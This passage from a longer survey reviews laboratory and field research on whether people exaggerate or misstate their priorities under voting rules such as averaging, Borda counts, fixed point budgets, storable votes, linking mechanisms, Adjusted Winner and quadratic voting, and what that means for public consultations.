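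In the first five rounds, subjects did not learn the results, and only about a quarter of their choices were the predicted extreme, with no sign of an increase from round to round. De Sinopoli and colleagues then began announcing the average after each round and let subjects keep the same position for five rounds at a time. Among subjects who did not know the distribution of positions, the share of extreme choices rose from 30% in the first two rounds of the first such block to 51% in the last two. In the next block, it rose from 39% to 60%.

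The drop from 51% to 39% came when subjects received new positions. This suggests that many of them had learned only whether a higher or lower number helped from their old position, rather than a general principle, and had to work it out again from the new one. Stakeholders in a yearly consultation usually keep the same position from year to year, and these subjects learned fastest when their positions stayed the same.

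Subjects near the ends of the line exaggerated most. In the version with known positions, people within three steps of an end chose the predicted extreme 58% of the time, compared with 23% for people within two steps of the centre. A person at 18 who expects an average of 10 has much more reason to exaggerate than a person at 11, who loses hardly anything by being honest. The people who exaggerate may therefore not be representative of everyone who takes part.

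The exaggeration made little difference to the decisions. When each position belongs to one person, the average of honest answers is 10. If everyone exaggerates to the limit, ten people choose 0, ten choose 20 and one chooses 10, so the average is still 10. The actual results in the last round of each block were close to 10. If most people's positions had been slightly below 10 and a few far above it, the same behaviour would have moved the result a long way towards 0.

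De Sinopoli and colleagues also ran the experiment using the median instead of the average, with 84 new subjects. Honesty was now the best strategy, but only about 20% of choices were honest, and the share did not grow with experience. Puppe and Rollmann's groups had almost the same rate of honesty under their normalised median. Evidently, people don't learn to be honest even when honesty is the best strategy, perhaps because a false report so seldom visibly hurts them.

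### When people can see how others have voted

People are more tempted to exaggerate when they know it will change the outcome. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, measured this effect with 144 subjects at the University of Bonn. Committees of three chose among four options by the Borda rule. Each voter gives 4 points to one option, 3 to another, 2 to a third and 1 to the last, and the option with the most points wins.

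If all three voters were honest, option b would win with 10 points, ahead of a with 9 and c with 8. One voter preferred a, with b a close second, and would honestly have given b 3 points. By giving b only 1 point, this voter could cut b's total to 8 and make a the winner. The false ballot is a form of exaggeration because it overstates the gap between a and b, though it does so through a ranking rather than a rating.

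Kube and Puppe told this voter what the other two preferred, but told the others only their own preferences. In half the committees, the informed voter also saw the ballots that the others had already cast. The difference was large:

| What the informed voter knew | Manipulation, first set of payoffs | Manipulation, second set of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The others' preferences | 11% | 17% |
| The others' preferences and their actual ballots | 50% | 52% |

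(The percentages in the bottom row refer only to cases in which a false ballot could improve the outcome.)

Nearly half of the informed voters who had not seen the ballots gave the most points to b, their second choice. They worried that the others might vote unpredictably and let c or d win, so they secured an acceptable result instead of trying for the best one. In a control experiment with 96 new subjects, where nobody knew anyone else's preferences, 81% of those in the same role ranked the options honestly.

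Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, let 135 students in Cyprus watch each other's votes in real time. In each of up to 80 rounds, groups of five chose a number from 1 to 100, and each person wanted it to be close to their own starting point. They could change their votes for a little over 20 seconds, while the screen showed where the group was heading and what each person would earn. When the result was the average of the votes, most votes ended up at one of the two extremes. The results were on average 4.6 points from what full exaggeration would predict and 8.5 points from what honest votes would have produced.

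Louis and colleagues had no groups that voted blind, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of this was due to the display. Kube and Puppe's comparison is better evidence on that point, but it involved three people and a single late voter who knew everything. Together, the two studies give an organiser good reason to hide totals until a consultation closes.

In the bus lane example, suppose respondents can see a running total, which is −2 shortly before the deadline, and Cal, whose honest rating is 1, has yet to answer. He can see that an honest answer will leave the proposal one point short of a tie and that a 3 will carry it. A top rating could never have hurt him, so the display doesn't change his best strategy, but it shows him that exaggerating will change the result, when otherwise he would know only that it might. In Bonn, that was enough to make a rare behaviour common. When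 there are three or more options, late respondents can also use the running total to see which rival to mark down.

In a consultation with thousands of responses, the same display might have the opposite effect on most individuals, because it would usually show that they could not change the result on their own. It would be more useful to an organised group, whose leaders could see how many members they need to mobilise and how strongly those members should answer.

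### Why people are more honest about dice

Experiments on lying seem to contradict this. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 studies of more than 44,000 people in 47 countries and concluded that people lie surprisingly little. In the standard design, a subject rolls a die in private and is paid according to the number they report. The experimenter can't tell whether any one subject lied, but can estimate how much a group lied by comparing its reports with what fair dice would produce. On average, subjects gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and this hardly changed when the stakes were much higher.

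In an experiment where subjects toss a coin in private and receive a prize for reporting heads, about half would report heads if all were honest, and everyone would if all who tossed tails lied. Giving up three-quarters of the possible gain from lying corresponds to about 63% reporting heads.

Some of this honesty seems to come from a dislike of lying itself, rather than from fear of looking dishonest or concern for someone else. *Why do people tell the truth?*, by López-Pérez and Spiegelman, reports that more than a third of subjects told the truth in a task designed so that none of the other motives researchers had proposed would lead anyone to do so.

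Few people reported honestly under the mean rule, even when exaggerating gained them only a cent or two, most likely because they did not think of it as lying. The instructions in Milan asked for a number, so a subject whose position was 15 could choose 20 because it was a good choice, without claiming that 20 was their position. In Karlsruhe, subjects submitted a budget proposal, and people often propose more than they expect to get. By contrast, someone who rolls a 2 on a die and reports a 5 has said something false.

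A question like "How important is this issue to you?" falls between the two. Answering it means making a statement about oneself, so a person who dislikes lying has more reason to hesitate than the subjects in Milan did. But no fact contradicts an exaggerated answer the way the number on a die contradicts a false report. Importance has no natural unit, so a resident who would be mildly annoyed by a bus lane can call it "very important" without feeling dishonest, and may even come to believe it. They may also suspect that the other side is exaggerating and see a high rating as a fair correction.

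This makes it risky to apply either set of figures to importance ratings. The honesty rates of 6% under the mean rule come from settings where a false report hardly counted as a lie, and the three-quarters figure comes from a setting where it plainly did. Still, the comparison suggests that question wording matters. "How many nights a week does the noise wake you?" has a true answer that the respondent knows, so answering falsely would feel more like misreporting a die roll.

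### False priorities in negotiation

Negotiators often say what matters to them, and it is well known that lying about this can win them concessions. Suppose an employer and a new recruit would both like the job to start in June. The recruit guesses this but says that starting in September is very important to her. She then agrees to June in return for a higher salary, even though she wanted June anyway. The psychologists Kathleen O'Connor and Peter Carnevale studied this tactic in a 1997 paper and described it in the title as "nasty but effective".

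The tactic carries a risk that exaggerating on a rating form does not. If the employer doesn't care much about the date, he may agree to September, leaving the recruit with a start date she never wanted. To use the tactic safely, a negotiator needs to know roughly what the other side wants.

This trick doesn't work on the simple sum in the roof terrace example, because it decides each issue separately and doesn't compensate anyone for losing. The trick could work on an aggregator that looks for compromises across issues or tries to give every stakeholder a fair share of wins. Such a system might treat a feigned defeat as a real sacrifice and make up for it on other issues. Stakeholders would then have a reason to overstate the importance of issues they expect to lose, and even to misstate their position on issues they don't care about.

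### From the laboratory to a public consultation

Unlike people answering a consultation, laboratory subjects earn money according to the result, play the same game many times, and have little else to think about. Puppe and Rollmann later ran a field experiment, described in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (2022). They invited 510 students in Karlsruhe to vote on real donations to two campus projects, a bicycle workshop and a garden. Each of the 30 groups of 17 could divide 100 euros between the projects, and the voters themselves received nothing. Half the groups used the mean rule and half used the median.

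This time there was no sign of widespread exaggeration. Of the 510 students, 140 voted, and their votes were no more extreme under the mean rule than under the median. When asked afterwards, only five of the 74 mean-rule voters said they had not voted for their true preference. One of them wanted 85 euros for the workshop, expected it to get 51, and voted for 100. Under the median rule, where there was much less to gain from exaggerating, six of 66 voters said the same.

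The absence of private payments and repeated rounds is a better explanation for this honesty than the size of the groups. Even in the laboratory, the honest share was highest in the first round, and the students in the field voted only once. The field groups had more members, but on average fewer than five people in each group voted, about as many as in the laboratory, so one vote could move the division by around 20 euros under the mean rule. The voters overestimated turnout, but still expected only about nine participants.

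The evidence for honesty is weaker than the laboratory evidence for exaggeration because Puppe and Rollmann did not know what the students really wanted. Modest exaggeration could go unnoticed among 140 votes, and people who exaggerate may not admit it in a questionnaire.

Professionals with a stake in the result skew their reports. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, examined 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event in which skiers perform tricks and each judge awards up to 100 points. Until 2018, the result was the plain average of five judges' scores. In that period, judges gave skiers from their own country 0.43 points more than the other judges did in men's events, and 0.58 more in women's. An extra half-point from one of five judges raises the average by 0.1, which would matter only in a very close contest.

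The International Ski Federation then enlarged the panel and began to discard the highest and lowest scores. The gap disappeared in men's events and fell to 0.21 points in women's. If judges had simply admired their compatriots' style more, a change in how scores were counted should not have affected the scores they gave, so the fall suggests that some of the favouritism was deliberate. However, about a year after the change, the federation also introduced an automatic alert for unusually large gaps between scores, which may have contributed to the fall.

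Louis and colleagues found much less benefit from the same remedy in Cyprus. Even when the rule discarded the highest and lowest of the five votes, students still cast most of their votes at one of the two extremes. The students voted anonymously, while the federation publishes every judge's scores by name and marks the ones it discarded. As Krumer and colleagues note, a judge who wants to seem fair has a reason to stay within the range that counts. Stakeholders who answer a consultation anonymously are more like the students than the judges.

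None of these studies involved a large group, so they provide little direct evidence about a consultation with thousands of participants. In Milan, a subject at 15 who chose 20 moved the average of 21 numbers by 0.24. Among 10,000 people, the same exaggeration would move it by 0.0005. Students' willingness to exaggerate for a cent doesn't show that people would do it for a tiny fraction of a cent.

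People in large groups also lack the feedback from which the students in Milan learned to exaggerate. A resident who writes 10 instead of 3 among thousands of answers will see no effect on the result, so they cannot discover by trial and error that exaggeration helps. They would have to work it out or hear it from someone else. In Milan, students who had taken a game theory course were more likely to choose the extremes. A bus users' association could easily explain to its members in a newsletter that exaggeration helps.

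## Does a fixed budget of points or votes bring out true priorities?

If each person has a fixed number of points to divide among the issues, they can't call everything vital, because raising one issue means lowering another. They can still gain by misreporting their priorities, but they do so by moving points from issues that look settled to issues that look close.

Suppose the council gives Ana, Ben and Cal 100 points each to divide between two proposals, X and Y. For all three, the true importance of X is 60 and that of Y is 40. All of them support X. Ana also supports Y, while Ben and Cal oppose it. The council adds up the points for each proposal and subtracts the points against it.

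| How the residents divide their points | Total for X | Total for Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are honest | +180 | −40 | X passes, Y fails |
| Ana puts all 100 on Y, the others are honest | +120 | +20 | Both pass |
| All three put all 100 on Y | 0 | −100 | Nobody has voted on X, Y fails |

When Ana moves her points, Y passes even though people's true concerns amounted to 80 points against it and 40 in favour. Any split that put more than 80 of her points on Y would have had the same effect. She loses nothing by moving them, because Ben's and Cal's points are enough to pass X.

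If Ben and Cal reason the same way, X receives no points, even though all three want it and care about it most. Any of them could have saved it with a single point, but each may have left that to the others. The totals would also mislead anyone who used them as a record of what residents care about.

Ana's move is riskier than exaggerating an unlimited rating, because she may lose the proposal she values most if she is wrong about X being safe. The value of a point to her is the importance of the issue multiplied by the chance that the point decides it. If she thinks an extra point has a 1% chance of deciding X and a 5% chance of deciding Y, it is worth 0.6 on X and 2 on Y, so she should spend it on Y. The more important issue reliably gets more points only when the chances are about equal.

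A budget also can't show whether one person cares more than another, which ratings were supposed to do. Everyone has 100 points, so a resident whose livelihood depends on both proposals has no more influence than one with a passing interest in them. At best, the points show which issue matters more to each person.

### Saving votes for the decisions that matter

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes in 2005 for committees that meet regularly. Her example was the council of the European Central Bank, which met every month to decide whether to change interest rates. In *An experimental study of storable votes* (2006), Casella, Gelman and Palfrey analysed a version in which each member casts one regular vote on every proposal and can add any number from a fixed stock of bonus votes. The side with more votes wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

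In their model, members learn how much they care about a proposal only when it comes up. Each member is equally likely to be for or against it, and knowing one member's preferences doesn't help predict anyone else's, or anyone's preferences on later proposals. So members never know that a proposal is safe, whereas Ana knew that X was.

Under these conditions, a member should never cast fewer votes on a proposal because it matters more. An extra vote today raises the member's chance of winning today, which is worth more when today's proposal is more important. It also lowers the member's chance of winning later, but that loss doesn't depend on the importance of today's proposal. So if an extra vote is worth casting on a proposal with an importance of 50, it is also worth casting on one with an importance of 80.

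The number of votes is still not an accurate measure of importance. When two members vote on two proposals and each has two bonus votes, a member's best strategy is to cast one vote on the first proposal if its importance to them is below half the maximum, and all three if it is above. A member who rates its importance at 51 out of 100 therefore casts the same three votes as a member who rates it at 99.

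Casella and her co-authors tested the scheme on 182 students at Caltech and UCLA. The students voted in groups of two, three or six on two or three proposals in a series, and each had as many bonus votes as there were proposals. For each proposal, a computer assigned every student a position and an importance score from 1 to 100, and students earned their score if the vote went their way. Most sessions had 30 rounds.

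Casella and colleagues scored the outcomes on a scale where 0 is the result of tossing a coin whenever the group disagrees, and 100 is the result of always choosing the side with the larger total importance. They compared these scores with what the same groups would have scored with one vote per person. Storable votes scored 38 points higher in pairs and 4 points higher in groups of six, but 3 points lower in groups of three. These results were very close to what perfectly strategic play would have produced. Overall, the groups captured 93% of the gain that storable votes could be expected to bring.

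The figure for pairs is less impressive than it looks, because two people with one vote each can only toss a coin when they disagree. A working-paper version, *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2003), also gives the theoretical results as shares of the most a group could earn. For pairs with two proposals, the shares are 93.7% with storable votes and 90% with ordinary ones.

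The loss in groups of three comes from the last proposal, on which everyone spends whatever they have left. If two members have already used both their bonus votes and the third has used neither, the third can outvote them three to two without caring much about the outcome. Ordinary majority voting already works well with three people, so the benefit from the first proposal does not make up for this loss.

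Students rarely followed the exact strategy that theory recommends. When voting in pairs, they should never have cast two votes on the first of two proposals, but the most common strategy was to cast one vote if the proposal was of low importance to them, two if it was of middling importance and three if it was of high importance. Still, nearly all of them gave more votes to what mattered more. In every session, more than half the students departed from this rule in fewer than 10% of their decisions.

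Casting more votes on bigger issues was enough to produce the gains. Every type of group would have earned less if the students had chosen their numbers of votes at random, but picking slightly wrong thresholds reduced earnings very little. In pairs with two proposals, the students' more moderate voting even helped, since both members do better if both sometimes cast two votes. The habit is easy to explain to a committee and does not require anyone to calculate an equilibrium.

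### Rationing strong claims

Storable votes recover only part of what honest answers would achieve. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005; journal version 2007), which Kikuchi and Koriyama cite, shows that an organiser can recover nearly all of it by limiting how often each person can give each answer across many similar decisions.

Suppose two people face many yes-or-no decisions, and each person is equally likely to be strongly for, weakly for, weakly against or strongly against each one. If there were only one decision, both would always claim to feel strongly. The linking mechanism requires each person to give each of the four answers on exactly a quarter of the decisions. It then applies the utilitarian rule to each decision as if all the answers were true.

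With a fixed budget, a person who feels strongly about one decision and weakly about another has to choose which one to mark as important. If they swapped their two answers, they would win more often on the decision they care less about. This reasoning holds only if they have no reason to think the other side will answer differently on the two decisions. Ana did have such a reason, so she misstated her priorities despite the budget.

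The general proof relies on the organiser's rule being efficient. Suppose Dana could gain by systematically swapping two of her answers. The quota fixes how often she gives each answer, so the others would face the same mix of reports from her and be no worse off. The organiser could then have built the swap into the rule, helping Dana without hurting anyone else. But an efficient rule cannot be improved this way, so the swap cannot help her.

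The quota itself forces some false answers, because a person who feels strongly about every decision must still describe some of those feelings as weak. If strong and weak feelings are equally likely and a person must claim each exactly half the time, an average of 25% of answers must be false with two decisions, 6% with 40 and 2% with 400. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that in general this share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions.

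People may lie somewhat more than the quota forces them to. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects the original theorem with an example of three decisions, each with options a, b and c. A person's favourites are a, a and b, but the quota requires them to name each option once. They could comply with one lie, by naming a, c and b. But if getting c on the second decision would be terrible, they would rather name a, b and c, which takes two lies. Ball and his co-authors prove that the number of lies is at most the minimum needed to meet the quota, multiplied by one less than the number of possible preferences. The share of false answers still falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows, so the main result still holds.

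Jackson and Sonnenschein's result depends on strong assumptions. Every decision must have the same options and the same odds of each preference, and the organiser must know those odds to set the quotas. Preferences must be independent across people and across decisions, and the outcome of one decision must not affect the value of another. If the decisions are spread over time, people must be patient enough to care about the later ones. With three or more people, the organiser must also check for collusion by comparing the joint pattern of answers with what independent people would produce, and replace suspicious answers with random ones.

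A council's decisions about bus lanes, libraries and school meals do not meet these conditions. The quota would also be unfair to people with unusually high stakes. A wheelchair user may care strongly about nearly every transport decision, but would have to call many of them unimportant. If the council set personal quotas to allow for this, everyone would have a reason to claim to care strongly about most things.

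### How people use rationed claims

*Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences* (Engelmann and Grimm, 2008) tested the linking mechanism with students in England. Two people always wanted different versions of a project. Getting their own version was worth 60 pence if their preference was strong and 30 pence if it was weak, and strong and weak preferences were equally likely. Each person said whether their preference was strong or weak. Whoever claimed the stronger preference got their version, and a coin toss settled ties.

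In one version, 24 students played 40 rounds with changing partners and could claim a strong preference as often as they liked. Another 24 did the same but could make that claim at most 20 times. Other groups had no limit but could build up trust in various ways. In the last column of the table, 100% means the person who cared more always won, and tossing a coin every time would give 50%.

| Conditions | Weak preferences stated honestly | Strong preferences stated honestly | Efficiency |
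|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, changing partners | 7.0% | 97.2% | 52.4% |
| At most 20 strong claims, changing partners | 85.7% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| No limit, same partner throughout | 11.6% | 97.9% | 55.0% |
| No limit, same partner, true preferences shown after each round | 5.6% | 98.8% | 52.4% |
| No limit, students choose partners within a group of four | 30.9% | 93.8% | 62.1% |

Without a limit, exaggeration left true importance with almost no influence on the decisions. Half of the 24 students claimed a strong preference in every round. With the limit, true importance regained most of its influence, even though only four of the 24 students who faced the limit were honest every time. Some ran out of strong claims near the end, while others held them back for fear of running out.

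Repeated contact was a poor substitute for the limit. Two partners who were always honest would each earn about 17% more on average than two who always exaggerated, but few pairs managed to cooperate. Revealing true preferences after each round did not help. Some students apparently stopped being honest permanently after seeing their partner exaggerate once. In questionnaires, some overestimated their own honesty and underestimated other people's. These results suggest that exposing exaggeration, or relying on long-standing relationships between stakeholders, may not be enough to stop it.

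Engelmann and Grimm's students dealt with one decision at a time, but people answering a consultation usually see all the issues together. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2009), in *A Simple Mechanism for Resolving Conflict*, studied voting on several issues at once with 162 students in Barcelona. Pairs of students disagreed about two, three or six issues. Each student had six votes to divide among the issues, and whoever cast more votes on an issue won it. A student's values for the issues always added up to 600 euro cents. Each session lasted 50 rounds.

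With two issues, a student does best by casting all six votes on the more valuable one, however small the difference. Both sides have the same number of votes, so a student who wins one issue must lose the other, unless both are tied, and votes can only affect which one the student wins. Someone who values the issues at 350 and 250 cents should vote 6 and 0, although an honest division would be close to even. Students did this 40% of the time in the first round and almost 90% in the last, so experience made them exaggerate more, as it did in the Milan experiment.

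This kind of exaggeration preserves the order of a person's priorities but hides how far apart they are. Suppose one student values the two issues at 500 and 100 cents, and the other values them at 350 and 250. The total is highest, at 750 cents, when the first student wins the first issue and the second student wins the second. If both put all their votes on the first issue, they tie on both issues, and coin tosses to break the ties give an average total of 600 cents. Quadratic voting is meant to discourage such extreme votes by making each additional vote on an issue use more of the budget than the last.

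With more issues, strategic voting is less extreme. In the three-issue version, a student who values the issues at 300, 200 and 100 cents should cast 4, 2 and 0 votes if voting strategically, and 3, 2 and 1 if voting in proportion to those values. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer found that students' votes were closer to the strategic prediction than to honest voting, yet the pairs earned nearly the maximum possible total. Most of the gain came from never giving fewer votes to a higher-valued issue, the same habit that made storable votes work.

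None of these experiments gave anyone Ana's opportunity. In the English and Barcelona experiments, the two sides disagreed about every issue, so no outcome was assured by agreement. In the American experiment, students could not tell in advance which proposals had wide support. The results are good evidence that a budget reveals the order of people's priorities when every issue looks equally open. But residents in a public consultation can often guess which proposals will pass easily and which will be close, and these experiments do not show how people would spend their points in that situation.

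### When the two sides know each other's priorities

Knowing what others want is especially useful under Adjusted Winner, a procedure that Steven Brams and Alan Taylor developed in the 1990s for dividing disputed items between two parties. Each party spreads 100 points over the items, and each item first goes to the party that gave it more points. The party with the higher total then hands over items, or shares of them, starting with the item on which the two parties' points are closest in proportion and continuing until the totals are equal. If both are honest, neither would prefer the other's share, both get the same number of points, and no other division would be better for both.

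Suppose Eva and Tom inherit a cottage and a boat. Eva truly values the cottage at 70 points and the boat at 30, while Tom truly values them at 40 and 60. If both report honestly, Eva gets the cottage and Tom gets the boat. Eva is ahead 70 to 60, so she gives Tom a one-eleventh share of the cottage, which leaves each with 63.6 points.

If Eva knows Tom's values, she can do better by reporting 41 for the cottage and 59 for the boat. She still wins the cottage by one point, but she now appears to be behind by 41 to 60, so Tom has to give her about 16% of the boat. Each then has 50.4 reported points, so the division looks fair, but Eva's share is actually worth 74.8 points to her.

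| Reports | True value to Eva | True value to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| Eva misreports, Tom is honest | 74.8 | 50.4 |
| Both misreport | 36.4 | 36.4 |

Eva gains by understating how much she wants her favourite item, which organisers would miss if they looked only for suspiciously high numbers. But this depends on Tom being honest. If he also understates his favourite, he reports 69 for the cottage and 31 for the boat, just enough to beat Eva's true value for the boat. The cottage then goes to Tom and the boat to Eva, so each gets the item they wanted less. After Tom hands over a small share of the cottage, both end up much worse off than if they had been honest.

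Adjusted Winner also requires items that the parties can share, such as a boat. This rules out many public decisions, such as whether to put a bus lane on a street.

Terry Daniel and James Parco published an experimental test of Adjusted Winner in 2005, which Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer cite as evidence that people do not always report their priorities truthfully when dividing things up. They add that such experiments cannot explain the false reports, because they lack a theory of what a strategic person would report. Someone who gives their favourite item too few points may be exploiting what they know about the other side, as Eva did, or may have misjudged how the procedure works.

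## Does quadratic voting make people report how much they care?

With ordinary points, a strategic person often does best to put everything on one issue. Quadratic voting discourages this by requiring more credits for each extra vote on an issue. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4, three take 9, and v votes take v². A person with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on a single issue or 5 votes on each of four. People who think a vote is equally likely to decide any issue do best to vote in proportion to how much they care about each. Those who think some issues are closer than others can still gain by moving credits to the close ones, but the rising number of credits needed for each extra vote limits how many they move.

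### Why the price is the square of the votes

Suppose issue k has an importance of uₖ to a voter, and she thinks that one more vote has a chance pₖ of tipping it. One more vote is then worth pₖuₖ to her. Once she has vₖ votes on the issue, further votes cost about 2vₖ credits each, because that is the rate at which v² grows. She should move credits between issues until the last credit brings the same gain everywhere, which means that pₖuₖ/2vₖ is the same for every issue. Her votes are therefore proportional to pₖuₖ. With a budget of B credits, they are

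vₖ = √B × pₖuₖ / √((p₁u₁)² + (p₂u₂)² + …)

Suppose a voter has 100 credits and two issues, whose importance to her is 3 and 4. If a vote is equally likely to tip either issue, she should cast 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, which uses 36 + 64 = 100 credits. Her votes are then proportional to how much she cares about each issue. If she thinks a vote is twice as likely to tip the first issue, she should cast about 8.3 votes on it and 5.5 on the second. Anyone who takes those votes as a measure of her priorities will wrongly conclude that she cares more about the first issue.

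If every vote cost one credit, the gain per credit would not fall as she added votes, so she would put all 100 credits on the issue with the larger pₖuₖ. That is the second issue if the chances are equal and the first if they are not.

Quadratic voting would have limited the strategic voting by Ana, Ben and Cal, who all supported proposal X, while only Ana supported Y. With an importance of 60 for X and 40 for Y, each voter would honestly cast about 8.3 votes on X and 5.5 on Y. Ana had got Y passed on her own by moving all her points to it. Under quadratic voting, those points would give her at most 10 votes, fewer than the 11.1 that Ben and Cal would together honestly cast against Y.

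The other danger was that all three would abandon X because it looked safe. If each of them thinks a vote is five times as likely to decide Y as X, the formula gives about 9.6 votes on Y and 2.9 on X. The first few votes on X use so little of each person's budget that everyone still casts some, so X still passes.

In *Quadratic Voting* (2018), the statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl proved that the square is the only price with this property. Their model assumes that all voters agree on the chance *p* that an extra vote tips the decision. If *v* votes cost *v* to the power *a*, the best number of votes for someone who places importance *u* on the issue is proportional to (*pu*) to the power 1/(*a* − 1). When *a* is 1.5, someone who cares twice as much casts four times as many votes, and when *a* is 3, only 1.4 times as many. Votes are proportional to importance only when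 *a* is 2, so only then does the side with the larger total importance always win. As *a* falls towards 1, the person who cares most decides everything. As *a* grows very large, everyone casts a single vote, which is majority rule.

### What Lalley and Weyl proved about large groups

*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) dropped the unrealistic assumption that all voters have the same chance of tipping a decision. Lalley and Weyl studied a single yes-or-no decision in which people buy votes with real money. Each person knows their own stake and how stakes are distributed in the population, but not any other person's stake, and stakes are independent of one another. They proved that the expected loss compared with the utilitarian choice shrinks to zero as the group grows, as long as people play an equilibrium in which those with the same stake buy the same number of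 votes.

Quadratic voting discourages exaggeration by charging a voter v² for v votes. If winning is worth G to her and each vote has a chance p of tipping the result, v votes bring her an expected net gain of pGv − v², which is highest at pG/2 votes. If she buys twice as many to look more concerned, she doubles her influence but pays four times as much, and her net gain falls to zero.

When the two sides have equal stakes on average, there is an equilibrium in which everyone buys votes nearly in proportion to how much they care. The equilibrium is different when one side has more at stake. Suppose a proposal's supporters are well ahead. If they all bought almost no votes because they thought their votes hardly mattered, a single determined opponent could buy enough to win. That threat keeps the chance of a close result from disappearing, so the supporters together buy enough votes to deter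 all but the most extreme opponents.

If the decision switches sharply enough from one side to the other, nearly everyone in this equilibrium buys a tiny number of votes, roughly in proportion to their stake. But an opponent whose stake is at the very end of the range, whom Lalley and Weyl call an extremist, buys enough votes to overturn the result alone. Someone whose stake is just short of the extremist threshold buys hardly any, so votes are a very poor guide to importance at that end of the range. The loss still shrinks to zero as the number of people, N, grows, because the probability that a group contains even one extremist falls in proportion to 1/N.

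In a real consultation, people don't know how everyone else's preferences are distributed. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) examines this case with approximate arguments rather than full proofs. (Weyl was at least 90% confident in the results he called claims and about 75% confident in those he called conjectures.) People tend to treat their own view as a clue to what others think, so supporters of the side expected to lose think a close result is more likely than their opponents do. They therefore buy more votes than their opponents for the same level of concern. Weyl's example is the 2012 American presidential election, which Republicans expected to be closer than Democrats did.

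In Weyl's examples, this does limited damage. He measures loss on a scale from 0%, where every decision is right, to 100%, where every decision is wrong. Quadratic voting never loses more than 5%. In an example based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, quadratic voting loses 4% and majority rule loses 47%. Majority rule does better when both sides have the same mix of strong and weak feelings. It then makes no errors in a large population, while quadratic voting can lose up to 2.2% if preferences follow a normal distribution.

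People may also overestimate their influence, some much more than others. If everyone overestimated it equally, votes would stay proportional to importance, so the distortion comes from differences between people. For an evenly balanced decision with normally distributed preferences, Weyl's formulas imply that quadratic voting would do as badly as majority rule only if the standard deviation of these errors reached about three-quarters of their average. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to how much people care.

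### Free credits and relative importance

Selling votes for money would give rich people more influence, so organisers usually give everyone the same number of free credits instead. But the proof for large groups depends on people paying money for their votes. In a one-off consultation, unspent credits are worthless, so even people who care very little have no reason to save any.

Like ordinary points, free credits can't show whether one person cares more than another. A voter for whom two issues have importance 30 and 40 casts 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, and so does a voter for whom they have importance 3 and 4. A third voter, who doesn't care about the first issue and for whom the second has importance 1, casts 10 votes on the second. She has more influence on it than the first voter, to whom it matters forty times as much, even though she has not misreported anything.

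Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, set out the conditions under which free credits would still lead to the utilitarian choice. Voters must believe that each vote is equally likely to matter, whichever issue it is cast on and however many votes they have already cast. People's overall levels of concern must also be similar, or the organiser must decide to treat them as equal. Casella and Sanchez add that if voters are fully strategic, the chance of mattering will not be exactly constant, and that nobody has worked out how such voters would behave under quadratic voting with several issues at once.

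In their shorter paper, Lalley and Weyl avoid part of this problem by letting people save credits for many future decisions. Saved credits then have value, because someone who cares little about today's issue can keep them for one they care about more. But Lalley and Weyl still define the best outcome in terms of credits, after assuming that society considers its distribution of credits fair.

The choice of issues also affects the votes. Suppose the organiser adds a third issue, which has an importance of 12 for the voter who cast 6 and 8 votes. She should now cast about 2.3, 3.1 and 9.2 votes. Her votes on the second issue fall from 8 to 3.1, though she cares about it as much as before. An organiser can therefore weaken a group's influence on one issue by putting another issue the group cares about on the same ballot.

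When several options compete and only one can win, a voter may even get the best result by giving another option more votes than her favourite. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, proved that this can happen under quadratic voting whether or not voters have a fixed budget. They also gave an efficient algorithm that takes everyone's ballots and checks whether a given voter could do better by changing theirs. A strategic voter with a computer could therefore do this calculation if she knew the other ballots.

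*Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making* (title shortened), a 2025 paper on quadratic voting and its generalization, argues that results should stay secret until everyone has voted, because the last voter could otherwise use the running totals to work out how best to allocate their votes.

### Trading votes and duplicate accounts

Under quadratic voting, casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits, so several people can cast more votes than one person with the same total credits. That encourages people to split votes among themselves. Suppose Dana cares only about X and Eli cares only about Y, and each has 100 credits. Alone, Dana can cast 10 votes on X and Eli can cast 10 on Y. If they agree to each spend 50 credits on X and 50 on Y, each casts about 7.1 votes per issue, so X and Y get about 14.1 votes each, 41% more than before. Both people now report equal concern for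 two issues when each cares about only one.

The benefit grows with the size of the group. If ten people with ten different causes each spread their credits equally across all ten causes, the votes for each cause rise from 10 to almost 32. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) models a similar attack on schemes that reward projects for past work, in which pairs of colluding voters split their voting power between their favourite projects. Projects can also cooperate by asking their supporters to divide their votes among the projects.

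Opponents can collude too. In an example from Georgescu and colleagues, five people cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on an issue, for a total of +3, and spend 157 credits between them. If they agree to cancel their opposing votes, they can cast 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 instead. The total is still +3, so the decision is the same, but they spend only 5 credits. Nobody spends more than before, and they have 152 more credits for other issues. An organiser who measured the issue's importance by the credits spent on it would think that hardly anyone cared about it.

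Such deals are hard to enforce if the ballot is secret. Once Eli has promised his votes, Dana can put all her credits on X, which gives it 17.1 votes and leaves Y with only Eli's 7.1. Eli has the same incentive to break the deal. Georgescu and colleagues therefore see complete secrecy, under which nobody can prove how they voted, as the main defence against such deals.

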